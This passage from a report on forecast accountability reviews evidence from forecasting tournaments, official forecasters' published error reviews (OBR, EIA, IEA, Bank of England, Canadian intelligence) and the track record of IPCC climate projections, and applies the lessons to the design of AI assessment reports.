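| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork both helped, but in most rows the largest improvement came from waiting. An untrained person working alone did better in the last week than a trained team did in the first. Forecasts in a printed report can't be delayed in this way, and are always made at the equivalent of the first week or well before it. In the second year, the benefit of training was statistically clear only in the middle period. Early certainty was especially unreliable, as answers that volunteers gave a 100% chance in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

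The superforecasters' scores are the most impressive but the hardest to apply. Mellers and colleagues selected these people for their results, so nobody can tell how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working with other strong forecasters. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with about 1.6 for ordinary teams. An assessment might get similar results by recruiting proven forecasters, but not by giving its existing panel a new title.

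Even the better methods did worse on some questions. One asked whether government forces would be in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.655. Anyone judging the methods by this question alone would have dropped both the training course and the teams.

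*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training. Each version took less than an hour, and the probability course improved average Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. In the first year, the average score was 0.19 instead of 0.21. The sample included only people who had answered more than 30 questions, so the effect on less committed volunteers may differ. A course in building scenarios did about as well in this sample, but Mellers and colleagues had found it less effective than the probability course in a broader sample.

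Experience alone helped much less. Volunteers who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although they had seen their scores. In the third year, untrained veterans scored 9% worse than untrained newcomers. People who revised their forecasts more often did better in most years, but they chose how often to revise, so keenness could explain both the revisions and the accuracy. These results give reason to doubt that reappointing last year's authors is enough to improve the next edition of an assessment.

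Chang and colleagues also asked trained volunteers which of the course's principles each forecast drew on. Forecasts that drew on comparison with similar past events had the best scores, and those that drew on post-mortems had the worst. Only 88 explanations mentioned post-mortems, and people usually hold one after they've got something wrong, so this doesn't mean that post-mortems do harm.

How far these findings apply to an AI report is uncertain, because the average question stayed open for 102 days, while AI reports make claims about 2030. Skilled forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead. By Tetlock's account, superforecaster teams predicted events 400 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted them 150 days ahead. Nobody has comparable figures for forecasts five or ten years ahead.

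Team members discussed the questions but submitted separate probabilities, whereas an expert panel that writes by consensus has to agree on wording that every member will sign. The tournament didn't test how this requirement affects accuracy. Its results support discussion followed by private forecasts, which a panel could adopt by recording each member's probabilities before drafting starts.

### Grading the answer or the method

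Politicians who judge intelligence agencies on single outcomes blame them first for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it rewards symbolic reforms over real ones. Many psychologists would rather hold people accountable for how they reached a judgment (*process* accountability) than for how it turned out (*outcome* accountability). Expert reports already get a good deal of process accountability, because reviewers check the sources and reasoning before publication.

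The Good Judgment Project compared the two in its last season, a ten-month run in 2014 and 2015. It trained most of its 1,850 volunteers, then told some that they would be graded only on accuracy and others that they would be graded only on process. Half of the process grade came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the volunteers' written reasons. A third, "hybrid" group was graded equally on accuracy and process.

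On 135 questions, the averaged forecasts scored 0.14 for the outcome group, 0.15 for the hybrid group and 0.165 for the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. Among individuals the gap was smaller still, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. Volunteers who weren't accountable for anything did much worse, but the project had recruited them separately and hadn't trained them.

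On early questions, individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Its members received new scores about three times a month. An annual assessment might have ten claims resolve in a year, so its writers would spend a long time in the early phase, when grading outcomes had not yet improved accuracy.

Process accountability did make the explanations more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their minds 10.6% of the time when they saw the process group's written reasons, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's and 9.9% for the hybrid group's. Whichever group had written the reasons, 85% of these changes were towards the truth. A public report has to persuade as well as predict, so the hybrid arrangement looks like the better model for it. That would mean reviewing the reasoning before publication and scoring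 the claims afterwards.

There is evidence against expecting too much from either. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports a series of studies in which accountability generally didn't improve judgment on very random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting AI policy is often both very random and politically charged.

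### Misremembering and explaining away

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports an experiment with students at two Israeli universities. Before President Nixon visited Peking and Moscow in 1972, the students estimated how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked 116 of them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This is *hindsight bias*, and *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) credits this experiment and another by Fischhoff with launching research on it.

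Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. By that line, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember having given it about 61% once it had happened. The bias appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and in 84% after three to six months, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events that hadn't happened.

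Writing a forecast down didn't seem to help students remember it accurately. Other students, who had made no forecasts and had to say what they *would* have predicted, were about as biased. Authors who review their last edition from memory will therefore underestimate how often events surprised them, and see less reason to change their methods. Outside reviewers are prone to judge authors too harshly, because people also exaggerate what others could have known. Both groups need to reread the old edition before they discuss how it turned out.

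A written record shows what an expert predicted, but the expert can still dispute whether the prediction was wrong. Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' political forecasts. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists the defences that experts offered when events did not match their forecasts: the timing was off, the prediction nearly came true, or they had bad luck.

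In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts readily accepted "it almost happened" when this helped defend their own forecast, especially if they preferred simple and settled answers. Experts who relied heavily on such defences also tended not to lower their confidence after a wrong forecast, while others did. The study was a survey, not a randomised experiment, and some of the excuses may have been true.

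Discussion between opponents doesn't reliably solve this. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Tetlock, Rosenberg, Karger and others, 2025), people who feared an AI catastrophe and people who doubted it discussed their disagreement at length, and neither side changed its views much.

"Right but early" is the most tempting defence for people who write about AI, because so many AI forecasts are about when something will happen. It is also hard to refute when the forecast gives no date, as when someone predicts that self-driving cars will arrive "soon".

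Authors can make the "only early" defence testable by giving probabilities for several dates, such as 20% by 2027, 50% by 2029 and 80% by 2032. If the event happens in 2031, readers can see how far off the timing was. An author who had instead written "80% by 2027" would receive a penalty of 0.64 that year, and the event's arrival in 2031 wouldn't cancel it. If she still thinks in 2027 that she was only early, she can publish a new date and probability, which the next edition can score as a separate claim.

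## Official forecasters that publish their own errors

Institutions can explain away a wrong forecast as easily as individual experts can, but some make this harder by publishing regular reviews of their own record. The cases here are a UK budget office, two energy agencies, a central bank and a Canadian intelligence unit. They were not randomly assigned to review their errors, and they forecast very different things, so comparing them can suggest why some changed their methods but can't prove it as an experiment could.

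### A budget office with a legal duty

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. By law, it must assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares outcomes for the financial year 2024–25 with the OBR's forecasts from one, two and five years before.

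The government borrowed £152 billion that year. In March 2024, just before the year began, the OBR had forecast £87 billion. It sorts the causes of such gaps into four groups:

- *policy changes* that ministers announced after the forecast;
- *economic factors*, such as higher inflation than the OBR expected;
- *classification changes*, when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector;
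- *forecasting differences*, meaning whatever is left over, including faults in the models of taxes and spending.

Nearly all of the miss came from spending, which was £64 billion higher than forecast. The OBR attributes about £26 billion of this to policy, £18 billion to the economy and £19 billion to forecasting differences. It uses the forecasting differences to decide which tax and spending models need work. Part of the £18 billion is also the OBR's own error, because it forecasts the economy too.

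The breakdown also shows errors that cancel out in the total. The forecast of government revenue was only £0.4 billion out, on a total of £1,139 billion. But economic factors had raised revenue by about £20 billion, and forecasting differences had lowered it by about the same amount.

The clearest case of a review changing a method concerns energy prices. When gas becomes more expensive, heating bills rise first. Workers then ask for higher wages and firms raise other prices, which economists call *second-round effects*. In March 2022 the OBR assumed that these would add 25% to the direct effect on inflation. In its 2023 review it concluded that they had added closer to 50%. It attributed the difference to a shortage of workers, the tendency of price rises to spread further when inflation is already high, and fixed-rate mortgages, which delayed the effect of higher interest rates. It then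 changed the assumption and updated its wage equations.

The OBR's forecasts didn't improve immediately after that review. In March 2024 it forecast inflation of 1.6% for 2024–25, and the outcome was 2.4%. Outside forecasters did better at about the same time. Their average forecast for the calendar year 2024 was 2.6%, the OBR's was 2.2%, and the outcome was 2.5%.

In 2026, conflict in the Middle East pushed energy prices up again. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecast smaller second-round effects than in 2022, because energy prices had risen less and there were fewer than half as many vacancies per unemployed person at the start of the year as at the start of 2022. The forecasters applied the reason for their earlier error rather than just copying the corrected percentage. They may still be wrong, since people who have lived through several years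 of high inflation may react more strongly to energy prices.

The OBR also uses the size of its past errors to draw a *fan chart*, a set of probability bands around its central forecast. The latest chart shows a one-in-five chance that inflation in 2027 will exceed 4.5%, and a similar chance that it will be below 2.5%. A run of large errors widens the bands even if nobody has worked out what caused them.

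Some errors recur because reviews take time. In 2025 the OBR found that it had overestimated how far ministries would underspend their budgets in 2023–24, and in 2026 it found the same error in its forecasts of capital budgets for 2024–25. It had made the 2024–25 forecasts by March 2024, before it could have reviewed 2023–24. An error that appears in two consecutive reviews is therefore evidence of a failure to learn only if the later forecast was made after the first review.

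Other errors are hard to trace to a cause. Some economists argue that the OBR underestimates how much government spending boosts growth. In October 2024 it forecast growth of 2% for 2025, including a boost from a large increase in spending. Growth was 1.4%, and the shortfall was about as large as the expected boost. The OBR concludes that it probably hadn't underestimated the effect, but admits that it can't tell how much of the miss came from the budget, because nobody can observe 2025 without the extra spending.

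### An energy agency's tables

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, projects American energy production, use and prices in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. Since 1996, it has compared its old projections with outcomes. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers 31 measures. The main figures for each are the average size of the error and the share of projections that were too high. If projections were unbiased, about half would be too high.

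| Measure | Average miss | Share too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96.2% |
| Electricity from coal | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Electricity from natural gas | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Electricity from wind | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Electricity from solar | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Electricity from nuclear power | 3.9% | 63.2% |

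The EIA's projections of energy use per dollar of GDP were off by an average of 11.7% and, more seriously, nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction. The EIA projected total electricity sales fairly well, but it expected far too much of the power to come from coal and too little from gas, wind and solar.

Projections from successive editions all missed the same boom in cheap shale gas, so the 97.8% figure for coal doesn't reflect many independent failures. Percentage errors also become very large when the actual value is close to zero. The average miss for net petroleum imports was 487.5%, partly because those imports shrank almost to nothing before the United States became a net exporter in late 2019.

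The averages also can't show whether the EIA is improving. They pool editions going back to 1994, so a few much better recent ones would barely change them. A reader has to use the longer tables to compare different editions' projections for the same number of years ahead, such as three.

The EIA traces part of the bias to a deliberate rule. Its main projection, the *Reference case*, assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times, so the projections for both were too low. New laws tended to make energy use more efficient, so projections of energy per dollar of GDP were too high. The agency has revised its modelling of renewables considerably since 2015, but it has kept the rule.

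A good reason to keep it is that a legislator deciding whether to extend a tax credit needs to know what would happen if the credit expired. But a company planning a power station needs to know what will probably happen, and the EIA's record suggests that the Reference case is a poor guide to that.

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) replaces tables of percentage errors with charts comparing the agency's various cases with what happened, and comes with a larger data file. Readers have lost a ready-made measure of bias, but they can now see whether events fell within the range of cases. In some years, natural gas production exceeded even the case that assumed unusually plentiful supply, so the EIA's main projection was too low and its range was too narrow. Like the main projection, the core alternative cases all assume that laws stay the same, so they don't cover changes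 in law, one of the main causes of the errors for wind and solar.

The EIA also changed its wording. In 2022 it described its projections as what it believed "would happen" under stated assumptions, and in 2026 it wrote "could happen". "Could" makes a projection harder to refute, as "may" did in the first AI100 report's forecast about self-driving cars.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. According to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), which reports on a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, even the agency's most ambitious scenarios fell far short of the actual growth in solar power. The article adds that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

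*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that shows how the error persisted. In one of the agency's scenarios, the world installs roughly the same amount of solar capacity each year. Every year, the agency raised the starting point to match the latest data and drew another flat line.

Suppose that the world installs 100 units this year and that installations grow by 25% a year. It will install about 1,026 units over the next five years, but a projection that holds installations at this year's level gives 500. A year later, the agency starts again from 125 units and projects 625, while the real five-year total will be about 1,282. The second projection is still too low by about half, because the new data corrected the starting point but not the assumption of no growth. Comparison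 with a baseline forecast in which growth continued would have exposed this error after an edition or two.

The IEA replies that its scenarios aren't forecasts. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports its head, Fatih Birol, making this point about a set of four scenarios, and Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* reports it as the agency's position. A scenario describes what would follow from certain conditions, such as governments carrying out their announced policies, and the people who write it needn't believe that those conditions will hold. Taylor's *Central reservations* defends the Bank of England's conditional forecasts in a similar way, arguing that they are "what-if" exercises and can justifiably miss when the assumed conditions don't occur. A low IEA figure for solar needn't be a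 mistake if governments supported solar more generously than the agency had assumed.

This defence is fair for a single missed number but much weaker for a long run of them. A scenario still contains a claim about what happens if its conditions hold, and a reviewer can test that claim by putting the real conditions into the model. Policies usually change little within a year, so a projection that falls short almost immediately probably has some other fault. Readers also take a set of scenarios as a range of plausible futures, and solar grew faster than the top of that range. The IEA encourages readers to rely on the *Outlook*, describing it as the world's most authoritative source of energy-market "analysis and projections" (quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth*, 2020).

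In July 2020 the OBR published three scenarios for the pandemic, none of them an official forecast, and it has since checked them twice against what happened. GDP stayed within their range. But the scenarios varied only how fast the economy recovered and all used the same path for inflation, so none allowed for the surge that came. Prices rose by 23.8% over five years, against 7.7% in the central scenario. By 2024–25, spending was £216 billion higher than in that scenario and revenue £180 billion higher, so the two differences largely cancelled out.

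Some critics see a motive behind the IEA's errors. Teske (2020), in *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review*, finds a consistent bias towards futures that disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible, along with too much optimism about nuclear power. The direction of the errors fits this explanation, but it would also fit ordinary caution about assuming that rapid growth will continue, or a rule like the EIA's that assumes laws stay unchanged, so the errors alone don't establish a motive.

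The IEA eventually changed its outlook for solar. pv magazine USA reported in 2020 that the agency had begun to take solar seriously, and the IEA's *New podcast episode explores solar power’s future growth* describes rapid growth in every scenario of the 2025 edition. Years of criticism may have helped, or the growth may have become too large to ignore. Scenarios, including AI scenarios such as *AI 2027*, could avoid much of this dispute by stating both the probability that their conditions will hold and the probability of the result if they do.

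### The Bank of England calls in a reviewer

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks. He found that their accuracy had worsened about as much as the Bank's, and judged that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

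Bernanke was more critical of the Bank's ability to learn from its errors. Its staff worked with outdated software and a central economic model that had significant faults, and years of makeshift repairs had made the system unwieldy. Work on the current forecast left them too little time to maintain the models behind it. They also tended to build each forecast by adjusting the last one, a habit Bernanke calls "incrementalism", and to override the model when its results looked wrong. Each adjustment might be sensible, but together they could hide changes in the economy that the model had missed. The Bank had official reviews in 2012 and 2015, so occasional reviews evidently weren't enough to keep its tools in order.

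Bernanke made 12 recommendations, which the Bank of England welcomed in its *Response to Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication* (2024). One was that staff should be responsible for pointing out significant errors and their sources. The first public result was the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January.

Bank staff used models to estimate what the Bank would have forecast in 2021 if it had known about later energy prices. Those prices accounted for about half of the peak error, and other global factors for most of the rest. The staff also compared the Bank's record with those of outside forecasters and several statistical models, using only data available at the time. None of the alternatives would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to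 common benchmarks.

That comparison offers limited reassurance, because it can't reveal faults that forecasters share, and Bernanke thought any faults in the Bank's methods were probably common to central banks in general. The direction of the Bank's errors was more informative. Its medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were still repeatedly too low after 2022, when the energy shock was no longer news. Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts* puts the gaps since mid-2021 at nearly two percentage points for inflation and almost three for wage growth. The Bank had also overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

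By the time the Bank of England published these results, it had improved the way its model handles energy, changed its assumption about how quickly interest rates affect the economy, and begun to monitor supply problems more often. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February, which presents its forecasts, included a box on the lessons. The Bank still lists the stubborn inflation after 2022, arguably the most important miss, as future work.

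Some of the changes may make later forecasts harder to score. The Bank used to present its forecast as the rate-setting committee's "best collective judgement", and now presents it as a baseline that a majority considers reasonable. This is more honest about disagreement but is a weaker claim. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) also discusses Bernanke's advice to retire the fan chart and use more scenarios. Scenarios may help the public understand risks better, but nobody can check their calibration unless they come with probabilities.

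Official figures can be revised after a forecast has been scored, which can change the score. The Bank's staff found that their forecasts of growth and the labour market looked better against the first official figures than against later revisions. By contrast, the OBR says a revision makes its old productivity forecasts look less over-optimistic in some years. In September 2026 the UK's statistics office revised its estimate of hours worked, which raised growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. A reviewer therefore has to record which version of the data produced each score.

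### Scoring secret reports

Intelligence agencies write their forecasts in prose and rarely publish scores for them. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) showed that researchers can still score these forecasts. Mandel and Barnes extracted 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports, each as a separate statement with its own probability, and recorded whether each event had happened. They also classified the forecasts by difficulty and policy importance, and compared junior with senior analysts.

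The analysts were good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. They were also well calibrated. Their main fault was *underconfidence*, which means that they were right more often than their probabilities implied. An underconfident analyst might say 75% for events that happen 90% of the time. The underconfidence was greater for difficult forecasts and for those that mattered most to policy. Few of the forecasts lay between 40% and 60%, so the analysts weren't just staying close to 50%.

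The analysts had been too cautious, and calibration improved substantially when Mandel and Barnes moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. An agency that hadn't checked its forecasts against outcomes might have told its analysts to be more cautious, because that is the natural advice after a public failure. Mandel and Barnes proposed a correction but didn't test whether the analysts made bolder forecasts afterwards.

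It also suggests that an assessment series can include more than ten checkable claims per edition. A sample of 1,514 is large enough to compare difficult questions with easy ones. The sample exists because a unit was willing to put probabilities on its judgments and researchers were willing to go through its reports one statement at a time.

### Publishing an error and correcting it

The EIA has published its errors for much longer than the Bank of England, and in more detail than most forecasters, yet its projections of coal power were almost always too high. Publishing errors evidently isn't enough to correct a forecast. The OBR stands out because its staff trace errors to particular models and publish a list of repairs, which they update with each review. For example, when they found that they had overestimated alcohol and tobacco revenue, they lowered the expected consumption of both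 in the November 2025 forecast. Repairs aren't always quick. The OBR has generally underestimated revenue from a tax on insurance premiums, and in 2026 it was still planning to review that model.

Correcting an error also depends on whether the forecaster is willing to give up the assumption that caused it. The OBR had no reason to defend its 25% assumption for second-round effects. The EIA wants to keep its rule of assuming that laws stay unchanged because it serves a purpose, so more scoring won't remove the resulting bias. The agency can then publish a second projection that drops the assumption, or at least tell readers how far and in which direction the first one usually misses.

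Other explanations fit these cases too. Errors in inflation forecasts show up within months, while some energy projections can't be checked for decades. The Bank also changed its methods after an expensive and very public failure, which may have mattered more than any review. The OBR's legal duty ensures that a review appears every year, but the Bank made changes without such a duty, so a legal duty isn't necessary for change.

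Changing a method doesn't prove that forecasts have improved, either. The best evidence would be smaller errors in later editions when forecasting equally far ahead, after allowing for how turbulent the years were. None of these bodies has yet shown this for the methods it changed. The inflation figures for 2027 will provide an early test of the OBR's new treatment of second-round effects.

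## Climate assessments: accurate projections and slow corrections

People who design international AI assessments often model them on the IPCC, which was founded in 1988. More than a thousand volunteer scientists write its reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science (Working Group I), the effects of climate change (Working Group II) and ways to limit emissions (Working Group III). Governments approve the summaries line by line. The first full report came out in 1990, and the fourth, from 2007, drew the most criticism.

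### Scoring old projections

Climate modellers have published temperature projections since 1970. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, was the first systematic review of them. It compared 17 projections, including those in the first three IPCC reports, with measured warming over periods ending in 2017 or earlier. Ten matched the measured warming to within the uncertainties, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

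Some of the misses came from the modellers' assumptions about emissions rather than their physics. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, mentions models that assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, roughly 40 too many, so they would have projected the wrong temperature even with perfect physics.

To separate the two causes, Hausfather and colleagues used *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, measured in watts per square metre.

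1. They worked out how much forcing the modellers had assumed, from published formulas where possible and otherwise from old charts.
2. They fitted a line to see how much the model warmed for each unit of added forcing.
3. They multiplied that by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to express the result in degrees: implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).
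4. They did the same for the real world, combining five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing.
5. They checked whether the two responses matched.

In 1988, James Hansen's NASA team published warming projections that featured in testimony to the US Congress. Scenario B, which the team thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its forcing also grew 27% faster than the actual forcing, mainly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes old refrigerants. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model projected roughly 21% too much warming for a given amount of forcing. That gap is within the uncertainties, and Scenario B counts as a match once its forcing is corrected.

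The correction raised the number of matches from 10 to 14. The table shows skill scores for some of the projections. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than a forecast of no change.

| Projection | Temperature alone | Corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
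| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Second IPCC report, 1995 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third IPCC report, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Mitchell's projection then counted as a miss, because its apparent accuracy had come from two errors that cancelled out. His model, like several others of the 1970s, ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made it respond too strongly to forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

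The result is good, but "14 of 17" slightly overstates it. The average skill was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Part of the rise in matches may come from uncertainty about the real forcing, because a wide margin of error makes a match easier. "No change" is also a weak baseline for projections from the 1990s, when warming was well under way. It is fairer for those from the early 1970s, when scientists had little evidence of warming and thought the world had been cooling. One member of the team works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, but the team published its code and data, so sceptics can redo the analysis.

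The correction is also more useful to modellers than to readers. Hausfather and colleagues argue, reasonably, that physicists can't be expected to predict emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth. But a city that had planned for Scenario B would have prepared for 54% more warming than occurred, whether the error came from the physics or the emissions.

### The ice that the scores left out

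The IPCC's projections were less accurate for sea level than for average surface temperature, which is among the best-measured quantities in climate science. Its 2001 report projected an average sea level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, according to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They attribute part of the gap to Antarctica and Greenland losing more ice than the IPCC had projected.

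The greatest long-term danger is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. The 2001 report described wide agreement that the ice sheet was very unlikely to cause a large rise this century. Researchers then saw parts of it changing much faster than their models had simulated. Some experts thought this was temporary noise, while others changed their minds about the ice sheet's future.

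Brysse and colleagues describe four options that the authors of the 2007 report had:

- use the existing models and warn readers about their faults;
- print several rough estimates, with a discussion of how credible each one was;
- print a range without any speeding up of the ice, and call it a probable lower bound;
- print such a range as the projection, assuming that the flow of the ice would stay about the same.

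The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with the caveat that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The report stated that there was "no consensus" on Antarctica's long-term future. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

Several of the authors have defended this as the best judgment possible at the time, and the rougher methods had not yet been peer reviewed. But calling the range a lower bound would have required no new science, and people who build sea walls would have known that the number was likely to be too low. The range is also hard for a reviewer to score, because it runs to 2100 and the authors can point to the caveat if the sea rises further.

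*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with participants and on IPCC documents. It concludes that IPCC authors became less certain about West Antarctica partly because of new evidence, and partly because of how the IPCC chose people for the writing groups and how those people worked together. This is awkward for any series that changes its authors. A different group might have written something else from the same evidence, but readers will assume that the evidence changed when one edition is less confident than the last.

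### Do expert panels err towards caution?

Brysse and colleagues treat the sea-level range as an example of a wider habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Fear of being wrong alone wouldn't explain this, because it should make scientists as wary of guessing too low as too high.

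Scientists also learn that false alarms hurt them more than underestimates do. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of causing panic for political reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe Arctic ozone loss did occur in the winter of 2010–11. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than those the IPCC had printed.

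The evidence for a general bias is mixed. Brysse and colleagues rely on a few earlier reviews, some of which used much of the same data, and they acknowledge that the first IPCC report overestimated warming. Hausfather and colleagues, with more years of data, found no systematic error in temperature projections. On hurricanes, the IPCC's claims were if anything slightly stronger than those of a later group of ten experts.

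Some of the IPCC's errors made the future look worse. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies, cites a Dutch government agency's finding that Working Group II's 2007 summary emphasised the harmful effects of climate change more than the full report did.

The case that climate assessments were too cautious is therefore strongest where authors left out something they couldn't model. Another example is the carbon in frozen Arctic soil, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. As of 2009, no IPCC projection had included the warming that releasing this carbon would cause.

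Seeking consensus may also lead assessments to underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes. The InterAcademy Council points to research in which informal procedures, especially those meant to reach agreement, had this effect. Extreme outcomes include surprisingly mild futures as well as terrible ones, so an assessment can't fix the problem by making every estimate more alarming.

### When new knowledge makes an estimate worse

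Successive assessments can also move away from the truth as scientists learn more, which some climate researchers call *negative learning*. Their main example is the ozone layer. In 1976 a US National Research Council report estimated that halocarbons would eventually destroy 7.5% of the ozone. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the council's next estimate was 16.5%. By 1984, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the National Academy of Sciences thought that total ozone might even increase. A year later, British scientists reported that 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared in a single spring. The models had left out chemical reactions on cloud particles in very cold air.

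This can happen even if every new finding is correct. Suppose three processes change the amount of ozone by −8%, +6% and −9%, for a total of −11%. The first assessment includes only the first process and forecasts −8%, which is three percentage points off. Researchers then discover the second process and measure it perfectly. The next assessment includes both and forecasts −2%, which is nine points off, and the error remains until someone finds the third process.

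Readers therefore can't assume that the latest edition is the most accurate, or that a series is close to the truth because its estimates have stopped changing. They also can't identify negative learning while it is happening, because they would need to know the right answer. *Negative learning in context* suggests judging past beliefs against "functional truth", meaning knowledge so reliable within its range that hardly anyone still tests it, such as Newton's physics. Knowledge of the ozone hole now meets that standard, but knowledge of West Antarctica, another suspected case of negative learning, doesn't yet.

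### The Himalayan glacier error

Working Group II's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a report by the campaign group WWF. The assessment's next sentence contradicted this claim, projecting that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

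This error could be found without waiting until 2035, and two reviewers nearly caught it before publication. The InterAcademy Council could reconstruct what happened because the IPCC had kept every review comment and reply. Six experts read the section in the first draft without criticising it. On the second draft, David Saltz, a reviewer from Israel, pointed out the contradiction, and the authors noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University wrote that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and suggested papers to read. The authors replied that they couldn't get hold of them. India's government called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for a reference or a deletion. The authors then cut and reworded the material in the summary, but the claim stayed in the full report.

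The Asia chapter, where the claim appeared, had received 1,553 comments on its two drafts, so more reviewers might have made matters worse. The InterAcademy Council recommended that review editors, who oversee how authors handle comments, pick out the most important ones and require detailed answers to those. It also asked for stricter checks on sources that weren't peer-reviewed. Banning such sources would have been impractical because they are often the only ones on local effects and costs. In the 2001 report, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I, but only 59% in Working Group II and 36% in Working Group III.

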